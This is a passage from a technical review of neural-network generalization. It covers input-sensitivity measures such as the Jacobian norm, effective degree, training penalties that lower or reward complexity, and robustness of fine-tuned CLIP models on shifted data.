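The benefit, if real, is compatible with the damage that Mehta and colleagues found. They used weights far above the usual size, whereas the larger weights here were only the standard size. They also tested the network's own predictions on ordinary images, which are made worse by random hidden signals that training barely changes. In the test with digits, such signals can still contain information about the photographs, and a classifier trained with new labels can use it. Tsoy and Konstantinov themselves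 warn that preserving random features may lower in-distribution accuracy.

The training settings may also have hidden a larger effect. Tsoy and Konstantinov used momentum, weight decay and randomly flipped images, and similar additions nearly erased the effect of the starting weights in experiments by Liu and colleagues. A clearer test would compare several initial scales above the standard one, with and without these additions, and measure accuracy on ordinary and shifted images.

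## Input sensitivity as a predictor of test accuracy

Liu and colleagues found that the networks with the worst test accuracy were also easier to mislead with tiny changes to an image. If this holds more widely, researchers could compare trained networks without labelled test data, by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes.

Among image classifiers that fit all their training examples, lower input sensitivity usually goes with higher accuracy on new images. However, the best-known measure of sensitivity also falls when a network becomes more confident. And in tasks where a small change to the input changes the correct answer, an accurate network has to be sensitive.

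### The Jacobian and its norm

Close to any given input, most networks behave almost like a linear function. The input-output Jacobian is the table of that function's slopes. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is

J_ij = ∂f_i / ∂x_j

which is how fast output *i* changes as input *j* increases. A network with ten outputs and 3,072 colour values as input has a Jacobian with 30,720 entries. The Frobenius norm condenses them into one number:

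‖J‖ = √(sum of all J_ij²)

This number describes the network's average response to random noise. Suppose each input changes by an independent random amount Δx_j with mean zero and a small variance *e*. Output *i* then changes by about

J_i1 × Δx_1 + J_i2 × Δx_2 + ...

Squaring this sum gives terms like J_i1² × Δx_1², whose average is J_i1² × e. It also gives cross terms like 2 × J_i1 × J_i2 × Δx_1 × Δx_2, which average zero because the changes are independent. Adding up what remains for all the outputs gives

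average of ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖² ≈ e × ‖J‖²

For example, a network with two inputs and two outputs might have slopes of 2 and 1 for one output and 0 and 2 for the other. The squared norm is 4 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 9. Noise with a variance of 0.01 produces an average squared change of 0.09, so the output typically moves by about 0.3.

Earlier researchers had used this norm in training penalties and in theoretical limits on a network's error. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested its link with accuracy in much larger experiments. They calculated the Jacobian after the softmax, a classifier's last step, which turns its raw outputs (logits) into probabilities, and averaged the norm over the test images. They also counted transitions, the times a neuron switches on or off as an image shifts sideways. The Jacobian norm measures how steep a function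 is, and the number of transitions roughly measures how often its slope changes.

### Thousands of image classifiers

Novak and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They restricted most of their analyses to networks with perfect training accuracy, or at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. Differences in test accuracy among these networks cannot come from some of them failing to fit the training data.

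They first compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in one respect:

- **Labels:** one network trained on the correct labels and the other on random ones.
- **Data augmentation:** one network trained on randomly shifted and flipped images and the other on the originals. Few networks reached 100% training accuracy with augmentation, so the researchers checked that it also raised test accuracy itself.
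- **Activation function:** one network used ReLU and the other HardSigmoid, which keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1.
- **Batch size:** one network trained on small batches of images and the other on all 50,000 at once. The full-batch networks used a different training algorithm, L-BFGS, so batch size may not be the only cause of the difference.

Correct labels, augmentation, ReLU and small batches all reduced both the Jacobian norm and the gap between training and test accuracy. The ReLU result surprised the researchers because a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, which might be expected to make it more sensitive to changes in its input. The number of transitions agreed with the norm in every comparison except small versus full batches.

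The researchers then varied the network settings together. The networks had up to 65 layers or up to 65,536 neurons per layer, and their initial weights ranged from half to eight times the usual size. Among the 2,160 networks that fit CIFAR-10 perfectly and the 2,097 that fit CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, those with a larger Jacobian norm still tended to have a larger accuracy gap. The number of transitions no longer predicted the gap, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch.

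The number of weights also predicted test accuracy poorly. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest network that could fit the data. Novak and colleagues conjecture that large networks have more solutions with low input sensitivity, while small ones need extreme weights to fit every example.

### Near and far from the training data

A function can be irregular in one region and almost flat in another. Novak and colleagues give the example of x³ sin(x), which looks more complex than x but stays within 0.00000001 of zero when x is between −0.01 and 0.01. To see whether networks behave similarly, they trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured its sensitivity along closed paths through the space of possible images.

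On paths through three training digits, the Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit. It was higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. It stayed roughly constant along random paths, which never come near a real image. Transitions followed the same pattern. Measurements on random inputs, or on a grid covering the whole input space, may therefore be a poor guide to how a trained network behaves on real data.

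### Confidence can hide a steep function

Novak and colleagues also asked whether the norm could identify errors on individual test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

Because of the softmax, if the network gives the correct class a probability *p*, the size of that class's row in the Jacobian is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), assuming that the slopes of the logits are similar everywhere. This product is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero when *p* is close to 1 or when *p* is close to 0, where the network is confident but wrong.

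The calculation is exact for two classes and a single input *x*. The probability of one class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where *z* is the logit and e is now the constant 2.718, and its slope is

dp/dx = p × (1 − p) × dz/dx

| Slope of the logit | Probability *p* | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.99 | about 0.04 |

The logit in the second row is four times as steep, but by the softmax measure the network looks about six times less sensitive.

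Making the logits larger has a similar effect. Where a logit is 2 and its slope is 1, the slope of the probability is about 0.1. Multiplying all of the network's logits by ten leaves every predicted class the same, but it raises the logit's slope to 10 and lowers the probability's slope to about 0.00000002. Both measures therefore depend on the scale of the logits as well as on how irregular the boundaries between classes are.

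The average softmax norm depends mostly on images the network classifies with low confidence. A network that fits every training image but has low confidence on many test images probably misclassifies many of them, so the norm may predict accuracy partly because it reflects low confidence. This would fit a footnote by Novak and colleagues saying that the norm of the raw outputs predicted test performance less well, although they did not publish the comparison. The dips near training digits are more reliable evidence about the function itself, because transitions, which don't involve the softmax, showed the same dips.

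### Measuring the raw outputs

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, reached the opposite conclusion about the softmax. They added random noise to test images and averaged the resulting changes in the raw outputs across classes. Their measure of sensitivity, *S*, was the variance of this average, which they compared with the test loss.

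Their argument starts from the standard division of a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, and variance is how much the predictions differ between runs. If the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, the researchers assume that bias is small and variance makes up most of the test loss. In a ReLU network without added constants, the same slopes that amplify the noise also amplify the image itself. For random weights, *S* therefore indicates how much the outputs vary. With *K* classes, this leads to

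test loss ≈ √( (K − 1)/(2K) × S × (input variance / noise variance) )

The derivation treats the weights as independent random numbers even after training, and the researchers call it crude, but it described their results well. In convolutional networks of several well-known designs trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss was 0.97. In separate comparisons, dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training) and batch normalization lowered both sensitivity and test loss.

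On four designs with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlations with test loss were weaker:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm after the softmax | 0.12 |
| Jacobian norm of the raw outputs | 0.41 |
| *S*, from the raw outputs | 0.65 |

Forouzesh and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first row to confidence. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in *accuracy*. Halving all of a classifier's outputs leaves its accuracy unchanged but roughly halves the loss and divides *S* by four. A measure that reflects the size of the outputs can therefore predict loss well without predicting accuracy.

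A test on MNIST supports this explanation. *S* had a correlation of 0.96 with test loss but −0.76 with the share of misclassified images, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer errors. After the researchers rescaled the outputs so that the networks' confidence better matched their accuracy, *S* still correlated strongly with loss (0.84) but hardly at all with errors (0.09).

Another weakness of *S* is that averaging over the classes measures only the change that all the logits share. Adding the same amount to every logit does not affect the probabilities. If noise raises one logit and lowers another equally, the probabilities change but the average does not. *S* is therefore informative only if shared changes are a good guide to the differences between logits, as they are in the simplified model with independent outputs.

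Forouzesh and colleagues also tested networks that predict house prices in Boston. These networks have no softmax, so confidence cannot distort the result. The more sensitive networks again had larger test errors. This is some evidence that the relationship extends beyond images, although it comes from one small dataset.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, report a similar advantage for measures based on outputs. They tested how well complexity, combined with a network's sensitivity to changes in its *weights*, explains the gap between training and test loss. They found that the size of the raw outputs, after subtracting each image's average, measured complexity more reliably than weight-based measures did. They also predicted loss, so the scale of the outputs may have contributed here too. Some of the differences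 between networks remained unexplained.

### Sensitivity before training

Forouzesh and colleagues found that the sensitivity of *untrained* networks also predicted their test loss after training. For a fully connected ReLU network with *D* inputs, *K* outputs and *M* layers of *H* neurons, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, they calculated

S = (D/K) × (H/2)^M × noise variance

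Raising half the number of neurons per layer to the power of the number of layers gives about 3.9 billion (250^4) for four layers of 500 neurons and about 3.8 billion (82.5^5) for five layers of 165. After training, these two networks had about the same sensitivity and test loss, and five-layer networks with fewer neurons per layer did better than both.

The formula ranks only networks whose initial weights are unusually large. In a layer with 500 inputs, a standard deviation of 1 is about 16 times the usual value for ReLU networks. The common methods for setting initial weights give untrained networks the same sensitivity at every width, so that sensitivity can't be used to choose between widths. Mehta and colleagues had shown that very large initial weights can damage generalization, and the results for untrained networks may largely reflect that effect.

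### Which changes a network responds to

A single norm also doesn't show which input changes a network is sensitive to. A good classifier should barely react to random noise but react strongly to a change that turns a cat into a dog. Each singular value of the Jacobian measures how strongly the network responds to one independent pattern of input change, and the squares of these values add up to the squared norm. A network whose only nonzero singular value is 10 has the same norm as a network with 100 singular values of 1, but it responds to only one pattern instead of 100.

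*Neural Expansion* (2026) measured the response of the last hidden layer in trained CIFAR-10 networks and found that typically only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero. It links this selectivity to good generalization. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) starts from a different hypothesis, that models need to respond to many independent patterns if they have to recognize combinations of features. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures sensitivity separately for coarse and fine image detail.

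### Transformers on images and text

Novak and colleagues limited their conclusions to image classification, where small changes to an image rarely change its correct label. They warned against assuming the same of other tasks, such as weather forecasting.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the measurements to transformers. They added noise to one patch of an image, or to one token of a text, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't change the predicted class, so this measure avoids the problem with the softmax. The table shows how often the class changed for CIFAR-10 networks with similar training accuracy.

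| Network | Type | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 36.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 8.3% |
| ConvMixer | Convolutional, works on patches | 8.3% |
| ViT-small | Transformer | 0.5% |
| ViT-simple | Transformer | 0.1% |

ConvMixer also divides images into patches, so patches alone do not explain the transformers' low sensitivity. On two text tasks, transformers were also less sensitive than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

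The two image transformers were also more accurate than DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on test images with almost every type of corruption, including blur and simulated weather. Four networks are too few to show that sensitivity predicts accuracy, since transformers differ from convolutional networks in many other ways. So Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a transformer to be less sensitive, which made it more robust.

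Sensitivity also gave an early sign of grokking in a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The network had fit its training data by about pass 500, but its test accuracy stayed low until pass 9,800. Its sensitivity to small amounts of noise began to fall steadily around pass 3,000.

### When the correct answer is sensitive

In another task, sensitivity *rose* before test accuracy improved. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, trained transformers to compute the parity (even or odd) of two or three particular input bits. The network had to learn which bits mattered, and some training labels were wrong. The researchers measured how similar the network's outputs stayed when many input bits changed at random. This stability fell during training until it matched that of the target function, and it fell before the network improved on new examples.

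The results differ from those on the addition task partly because the type of change was different. In the addition task, Vasudeva and colleagues slightly disturbed the network's internal codes for the numbers, which left the numbers recognizable and the correct answer unchanged. In the parity task, flipping one relevant bit reverses the correct answer, so a network whose output stayed the same after such a flip would be wrong about half the time.

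Theory also indicates that transformers are biased towards insensitive functions and that how much this bias helps depends on the task. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that, for long inputs, a transformer can only fit a sensitive function with weights so finely adjusted that small changes ruin the fit. It predicts that transformers generalize well to the extent that real data has limited sensitivity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related bias for transformers with random weights, but, at least for inputs of practical length, transformers learned a function that the theory predicts is effectively unlearnable.

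The bias can do harm when the training inputs contain errors. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each bit the learner sees has a 25% chance of being wrong. When the learner sees 111, the true bits are 111 only 42% of the time, so 0 is the better guess. The table compares the correct rule with always answering 0.

| Rule | Errors on noisy inputs | Errors on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
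| 1 only for 111 | 14.5% | 0% |
| Always 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The rule that ignores its input has no sensitivity, and it scores better than the other rule on noisy data. Choosing between the two rules by lower sensitivity, or by score on noisy validation data, would give the wrong one for clean inputs.

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in trained transformers. On randomly chosen functions of a few bits, the networks typically reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data but did not learn the true function. They did learn some parity and majority functions, for which the correct rule is also the best one for noisy inputs. LSTMs have a weaker bias towards insensitive functions, but they generally failed too, even on the parity and majority functions that transformers could learn.

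## Training penalties that lower or raise complexity

The studies of input sensitivity mostly measured complexity after training. Researchers can also add a complexity term to the training loss, which lets them lower or raise complexity while keeping the architecture and data the same.

Penalties that lower complexity often improve accuracy, but the size of the gain depends on the complexity measure and the inputs used to compute it. Rewards for complexity are much rarer. The closest experiments rewarded large weights or steep functions, and they mainly examined uncertainty or gaps between groups rather than accuracy on shifted data.

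### How a complexity term enters the loss

The usual form is

total loss = task loss + λ × complexity

The total loss is the task loss, which measures errors on the training data, plus a coefficient λ times the function's complexity. Suppose two functions both have a task loss of 0.10, and their complexities are 2 and 5. With λ = 0.01, their total losses are 0.12 and 0.15, so training favours the simpler function. With λ = −0.01, they are 0.08 and 0.05, so training favours the more complex one.

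Most complexity measures have a minimum of zero, which a constant function reaches, but no maximum. If the penalty's weight λ is negative, so that training rewards complexity, the total loss can keep falling as the function becomes more complex, even while the network's errors grow. The reward therefore needs a limit, such as a target value for complexity or a rule that switches the reward off when the task loss gets too high.

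### Penalties on the Jacobian norm

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun made the earliest known attempt to penalize a network's sensitivity to its inputs, in papers from 1991 and 1992. They penalized the squared derivatives of the training loss with respect to the inputs. They called the method double backpropagation because it needs a second round of backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's derivatives by working backwards through its layers.

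Later researchers penalized the slopes of the network's outputs instead. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues found that this helped most when there were few training images. In one test with data augmentation, it raised accuracy only from 46.75% to 47.51%. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori also found the largest gains on small training sets. They noted that a network could be flat at the training points and steep everywhere else, but gradient descent did not find such solutions in their experiments.

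Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, which is expensive with a thousand classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimated its norm with a random direction *v* of length 1 in the space of outputs:

‖J‖² = number of classes × average of ‖vJ‖² over all directions *v*

In the earlier example, the network has slopes of 2 and 1 for one output and 0 and 2 for the other, so the squared norm is 9. If *v* picks out the first output, the estimate is 2 × (4 + 1) = 10, and if it picks out the second, the estimate is 2 × 4 = 8. One random direction per image was accurate enough in practice, and training on MNIST with it took only about 1.3 times as long.

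Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and tested it on both MNIST and USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits. They compared their penalty with weight decay and dropout:

| Training | Jacobian norm | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 32.9 | 98.9% | 80.4% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% | 81.9% |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
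| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0% | 81.3% |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1% | 85.7% |

The Jacobian penalty cut the norm to a thirtieth, but accuracy barely changed on MNIST and rose by less than a point on USPS. Adding the other two methods raised USPS accuracy by another 4.4 points while leaving the norm about the same, so the smaller norm doesn't explain most of the improvement on shifted data. The penalty helped more clearly against random noise and small changes chosen to mislead the network.

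*Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019) reports that penalizing the Jacobians of hidden layers lowered test error on CIFAR-10. Its experiments used low learning rates or no data augmentation, settings in which networks usually generalize worse.

A Jacobian penalty also discourages high frequencies, as *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) explains. The wave sin(kx) has an average squared slope of k²/2, so doubling its frequency quadruples the penalty.

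### Ordinary training methods that have the same effect

*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's geometric complexity as the average of ‖J‖² over the training inputs, computed from the logits. Hoffman and colleagues penalized this same quantity. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so geometric complexity equals the sum of the squared weights, and weight decay penalizes it directly. In a ReLU network the slopes near an input are products of weights from all the layers, and smaller weights usually make these products smaller.

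In experiments mainly with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Dherin and colleagues found that several common techniques lowered geometric complexity:

- weight decay
- spectral regularization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input
- flatness regularization, which discourages weights at which the loss is steep
- random errors in the training labels
- higher learning rates and smaller batches

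Higher learning rates and smaller batches also raised test accuracy among networks that had all reached zero training loss. The explanation starts from earlier work showing that gradient descent with step size *h* behaves approximately as if it minimized

task loss + (h/4) × ‖slope of the loss with respect to the weights‖²

Larger steps favour weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. Dherin and colleagues proved an inequality that, under certain conditions, extends this to small changes in the inputs.

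Novak and colleagues found that random labels raise the Jacobian norm. The apparent conflict with the result for label errors may arise because they measured the norm after the softmax, where low confidence increases it. Label errors raise the loss on confident predictions, which could shrink the logits and so lower geometric complexity without making the boundaries between classes simpler.

Adding an explicit penalty on geometric complexity to the loss raised test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, these techniques may not all work by lowering geometric complexity. In tests by Hoffman and colleagues, weight decay improved accuracy more than the Jacobian penalty did, although it left the Jacobian norm four times as high. When Dherin and colleagues varied the width of the network, test loss plotted against geometric complexity followed a noisy U-shape, with the lowest loss at an intermediate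 complexity.

### Effective degree

The Jacobian describes a function at single points. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on polynomial representations, instead measured how a network's outputs vary between data points:

1. Draw two data points and blend them in different proportions, from all of one to all of the other.
2. Compute the network's outputs for several of these blends.
3. Fit each output with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial for each degree.
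4. Multiply the size of each coefficient c_k by its degree *k* and add up the results.
5. Average over the outputs and over many pairs of data points.

Step 4 gives the effective degree:

ED = Σ k × |c_k|

Dividing by the sum of all |c_k| gives a normalized version, which does not change when all the outputs double.

Let *t* run from −1 at one data point to 1 at the other. The Chebyshev polynomials of degree 1 and 3 are T₁ = t and T₃ = 4t³ − 3t. The table compares two functions that agree at both data points.

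| Output along the path | Values at the two data points | Effective degree | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.4 T₁ | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 + 0.1 T₁ + 0.3 T₃ | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.11 |

The first function rises in a straight line. The second rises to about 0.75, falls to about 0.25 and then rises again. Both fit the two training points equally well, but their effective degrees differ.

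Using paths keeps the calculation manageable. A general polynomial of degree 3 in the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.8 billion coefficients, while one along a path has four. Zhang and colleagues proved that this simplification loses little information about degree, because a polynomial with a higher degree than another also has a higher degree along almost every random path.

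To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Networks with a higher effective degree had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, and this correlation was stronger than for measures of sharpness (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change). In CLIP models fine-tuned by other researchers on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, effective degree still rose as the gap grew, but sharpness fell. For each measure, Zhang and colleagues reported the variant with the best correlation, which may make the correlations look somewhat stronger than they are.

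Effective degree also tracked grokking in a transformer that learned division modulo 97. It rose while the network memorized the training examples, peaked around the time validation loss dropped, and then declined.

### Effective degree as a penalty

Zhang and colleagues added effective degree to the loss with a positive coefficient. In classification, they usually replaced the network's outputs at the two ends of each path with the correct labels. This kept the penalty from hindering learning early in training, when the network has to stop giving every image the same output.

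The model was ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison methods were sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights around which the loss stays low, and mixup, which trains on blended images with blended labels. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added method | 87.80% ± 1.17 |
| Jacobian penalty | 87.81% ± 0.17 |
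| Sharpness-aware minimization | 87.85% ± 1.27 |
| Mixup | 88.83% ± 1.48 |
| Effective degree, network's own outputs at the ends | 90.00% ± 0.60 |
| Effective degree, correct labels at the ends | 90.82% ± 0.11 |
| Effective degree, paths between random-noise images | 87.31% ± 0.80 |

The Jacobian penalty raised accuracy by 0.01 points, even though the researchers tried five strengths and reported the one with the best test accuracy. The effective degree penalty raised it by about 3 points. Both penalties favour simpler functions, so a general benefit of simplicity does not explain the difference.

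Where each penalty acts may matter more. The Jacobian penalty flattens the function at the training images, where Novak and colleagues found that trained networks are already relatively insensitive to input changes. The effective-degree penalty straightens the function along paths between the images. The test with random noise supports this explanation, since the gain disappeared when the paths no longer ran near real photographs.

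Running the network on blended images, as mixup does, could explain part of the gain, but mixup itself gained only about a point, and the effective-degree penalty worked well even without the correct labels at the ends.

On ImageNet, the penalty raised the accuracy of a larger transformer from 71.37% to 72.76%. With a stronger training recipe, it raised accuracy less, from 74.42% to 75.01%.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, fine-tuned it on ImageNet, and tested it on ImageNet and five collections of shifted data. The table gives the results for the ViT-B/16 version.

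| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.35% | 82.19% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 70.89% | 72.04% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 65.32% | 66.30% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that misled earlier networks) | 36.63% | 39.81% |
| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 45.45% | 47.53% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 50.14% | 50.76% |

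The average gain on the five shifted collections was 1.6 points, about twice the gain on ImageNet. A smaller version of CLIP gained 1.3 points on average on the same collections.

The penalty seems to have done more than keep the network's weights close to those of the original CLIP. To improve accuracy on shifted data, researchers sometimes average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which also brings them closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues did this in many proportions, and the penalty gave a better combination of ordinary and shifted accuracy throughout.

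Results on text were weaker, with gains of 0.1 to 0.9 points on three tasks. On two of those tasks, the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. In four video games, agents with the penalty did better on new levels or learned faster. The researchers applied the penalty only to the part of the agent that chooses actions. They expected it to harm the part that predicts future rewards, because those predictions may need to change abruptly, for example at the edge of a cliff.

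### A simple cue that the penalty did not correct

Zhang and colleagues looked for a failure using MNIST-CIFAR images, in which either the digit or the photograph is enough to predict the label. ViT-Tiny reached 99.85% accuracy without the penalty and 99.90% with it. When the researchers randomized the digits, accuracy fell to 48.05% and 47.95% respectively, about chance level. Randomizing the photographs did not change accuracy, so both networks had learned to use only the digit.

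This result is unsurprising, since Shah and colleagues had found that networks kept relying on the simplest feature under various kinds of regularization. It also cannot show whether the penalty makes such reliance worse, because the ordinary network already made no use of the photographs and the penalty could not reduce that further. A better test would start with a network that uses both cues.

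### Experiments that reward complexity

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, reversed the sign of a penalty on weights. They wanted ensembles whose members disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so that disagreement can serve as a warning. Some other methods penalize the members for agreeing, but here each network trains separately with

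total loss = task loss − λ × average of log(weight²)

The coefficient λ turns the reward on (λ = 1) while the task loss is at or below a chosen threshold and off (λ = 0) when it is above. With the reward always on, the loss exploded.

The reward mostly enlarges weights that have little effect on the model's outputs for the training data. In a linear model, changing a weight by *a* adds about *a*² × *s*² to the squared error, where *s*² is the average square of the input that the weight multiplies. If *s*² is 1, a change of 1 adds 1 to the error. If *s*² is 0.01, the weight can change by 10 for the same increase in error. The model then stays accurate near the training data, but its outputs can vary wildly when the inputs to those weights are much larger than in training.

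On Fashion-MNIST, the reward lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 87.2%, a drop much larger than the variation between repetitions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.7% without the reward and 91.8% with it, but there the ensemble replaced only the last layer of an already trained network.

For shifted data, the researchers reported how well the ensembles recognized images foreign to their training data and how well they estimated their own uncertainty. In one task, the networks counted vehicles in traffic camera images. The reward improved an error score (lower is better) from 6.04 to 3.64 on unfamiliar cameras but worsened it from 1.03 to 1.18 on familiar ones. This score depends on the stated uncertainty as well as the count, so it can improve without the counts becoming more accurate. Some decline on familiar data was also part of the design, since the threshold allowed a loss 25% above an ordinary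 ensemble's validation loss.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about complexity, because it rewarded large weights and did not measure the complexity of the learned functions. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, acted on the function itself by giving its input sensitivity a target *C*:

total loss = task loss + 10 × (Jacobian norm − C)²

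A low target norm pushes the network towards simpler functions, and a high one pushes it towards more complex functions. The penalty grows as the norm moves away from the target in either direction, so the norm cannot increase without limit.

The researchers wanted to know whether simplicity bias makes networks neglect harder groups of examples. If separately trained networks reach 95% accuracy on an easy group and 75% on a hard one, the gap is 20 points. A single network trained on both groups with a gap of 24 points has amplified it by a factor of 1.2. For ResNet-18 on pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the factor was 1.19 without the penalty. With the penalty, it was below 1 for every target complexity they tried, low or high.

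The smaller gap cannot be attributed to added complexity, because low complexity targets also reduced it. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better predictions, either. Several simple models had low factors because they did poorly on both groups. Bell and Sagun did not test the penalty on shifted data.

### Negative penalties in linear regression

Researchers understand the effect of a negative coefficient best in ridge regression, which fits a linear function with a penalty on its squared weights. With a single input *x*, the best weight is

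w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

If Σxy is 8 and Σx² is 10, the weight is 0.8 without a penalty. It falls to 0.67 with λ = 2 and rises to 1.0 with λ = −2. As λ approaches −10, the weight grows without limit.

In a linear model, geometric complexity equals the sum of the squared weights, so a negative λ directly rewards it. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) shows that lowering λ within the safe range steadily raises the model's effective complexity. The increase is largest in directions where the inputs vary little, which ordinary penalties suppress most.

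Such a reward can improve predictions on shifted data. If the true slope is 0.8 in the training data but 1.0 in the new data, λ = −2 gives exactly the right weight in the example above, and any positive λ makes the error worse. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, proved general conditions for the sign of the best coefficient. It can be negative when the inputs shift or when their relation to the answer changes, even if there are more examples than weights. The sign can't be determined from the training data alone, because it depends on how the training and test data relate. These results are about the steepness of linear functions, which have no bends, so they do not show what happens when a reward makes a neural network more irregular.

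### Weakening the bias without a complexity reward

Some methods encourage networks to use complex features without rewarding complexity itself. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes penalizing a network when its internal features cannot be reconstructed from its logits. The last layer then has to use many different features instead of repeated copies of a simple one.

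Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, changed the training data instead. Early in training, they grouped the examples by the network's outputs, identified those the network had already learned, and showed it the others more often. This improved accuracy on ordinary test data.

They also proved that, in a two-layer convolutional network, sharpness-aware minimization learns simple and complex features more evenly than gradient descent does. Yet this method is closely related to the flatness penalties that lowered geometric complexity in the experiments by Dherin and colleagues. A technique may therefore make a function less steep and also weaken its reliance on simple features, so whether it counts as a simplicity penalty or a remedy for simplicity bias depends on how simplicity is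 measured.

### Why gains from penalties do not prove that rewards do harm

Zhang and colleagues tested only positive coefficients, and they compared no penalty with fairly strong ones (λ = 2 in the best CIFAR-10 runs), so their experiments do not show what happens close to zero. If accuracy changes smoothly with λ and a tiny penalty raises it, an equally tiny reward must lower it by about the same amount. But accuracy might be flat near zero, or it might improve in both directions, as the gap between groups did in Bell and Sagun's experiment.

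A reward for complexity also doesn't specify which kind the network should add. In modular addition, for example, sine waves help only if they have the right period. If a general reward lowered accuracy, the network may have added the wrong kind of complexity.

On shifted data, rewarding complexity could help if the unreliable cue is simple and hurt if the cue is complicated, for the reasons Marty and colleagues gave.

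A direct test would be to train the same network with a range of negative and positive penalty coefficients, compare only runs that fit the training data equally well, and report accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. The complexity measure would need to ignore the scale of the outputs, as the normalized effective degree does. Otherwise, training could increase the reward for complexity by multiplying the logits, without changing any predicted class.

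## Shifted test data: CLIP models and coloured digits

Few of the penalty experiments made a network more complex and then measured its accuracy on shifted data. Xiaoguang Chang, Teng Wang and Changyin Sun did this in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, where they fine-tuned several versions of CLIP with different strengths of simplicity bias. A stronger bias usually helped the convolutional versions. Weakening the bias in the transformer version gave mixed results on shifted data, and many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

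Marty and colleagues tested their compression theory by changing the data rather than the network. The network's preference for simplicity protected it from a complex misleading cue, but only up to a certain amount of training data.

### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's list with the lists for captions such as "a photo of a dog", one caption per class, and picks the class whose caption is the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

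Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled data for one task, usually makes CLIP more accurate on that task. But *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), fine-tuning a large version of CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 73.4% to 68.6%.

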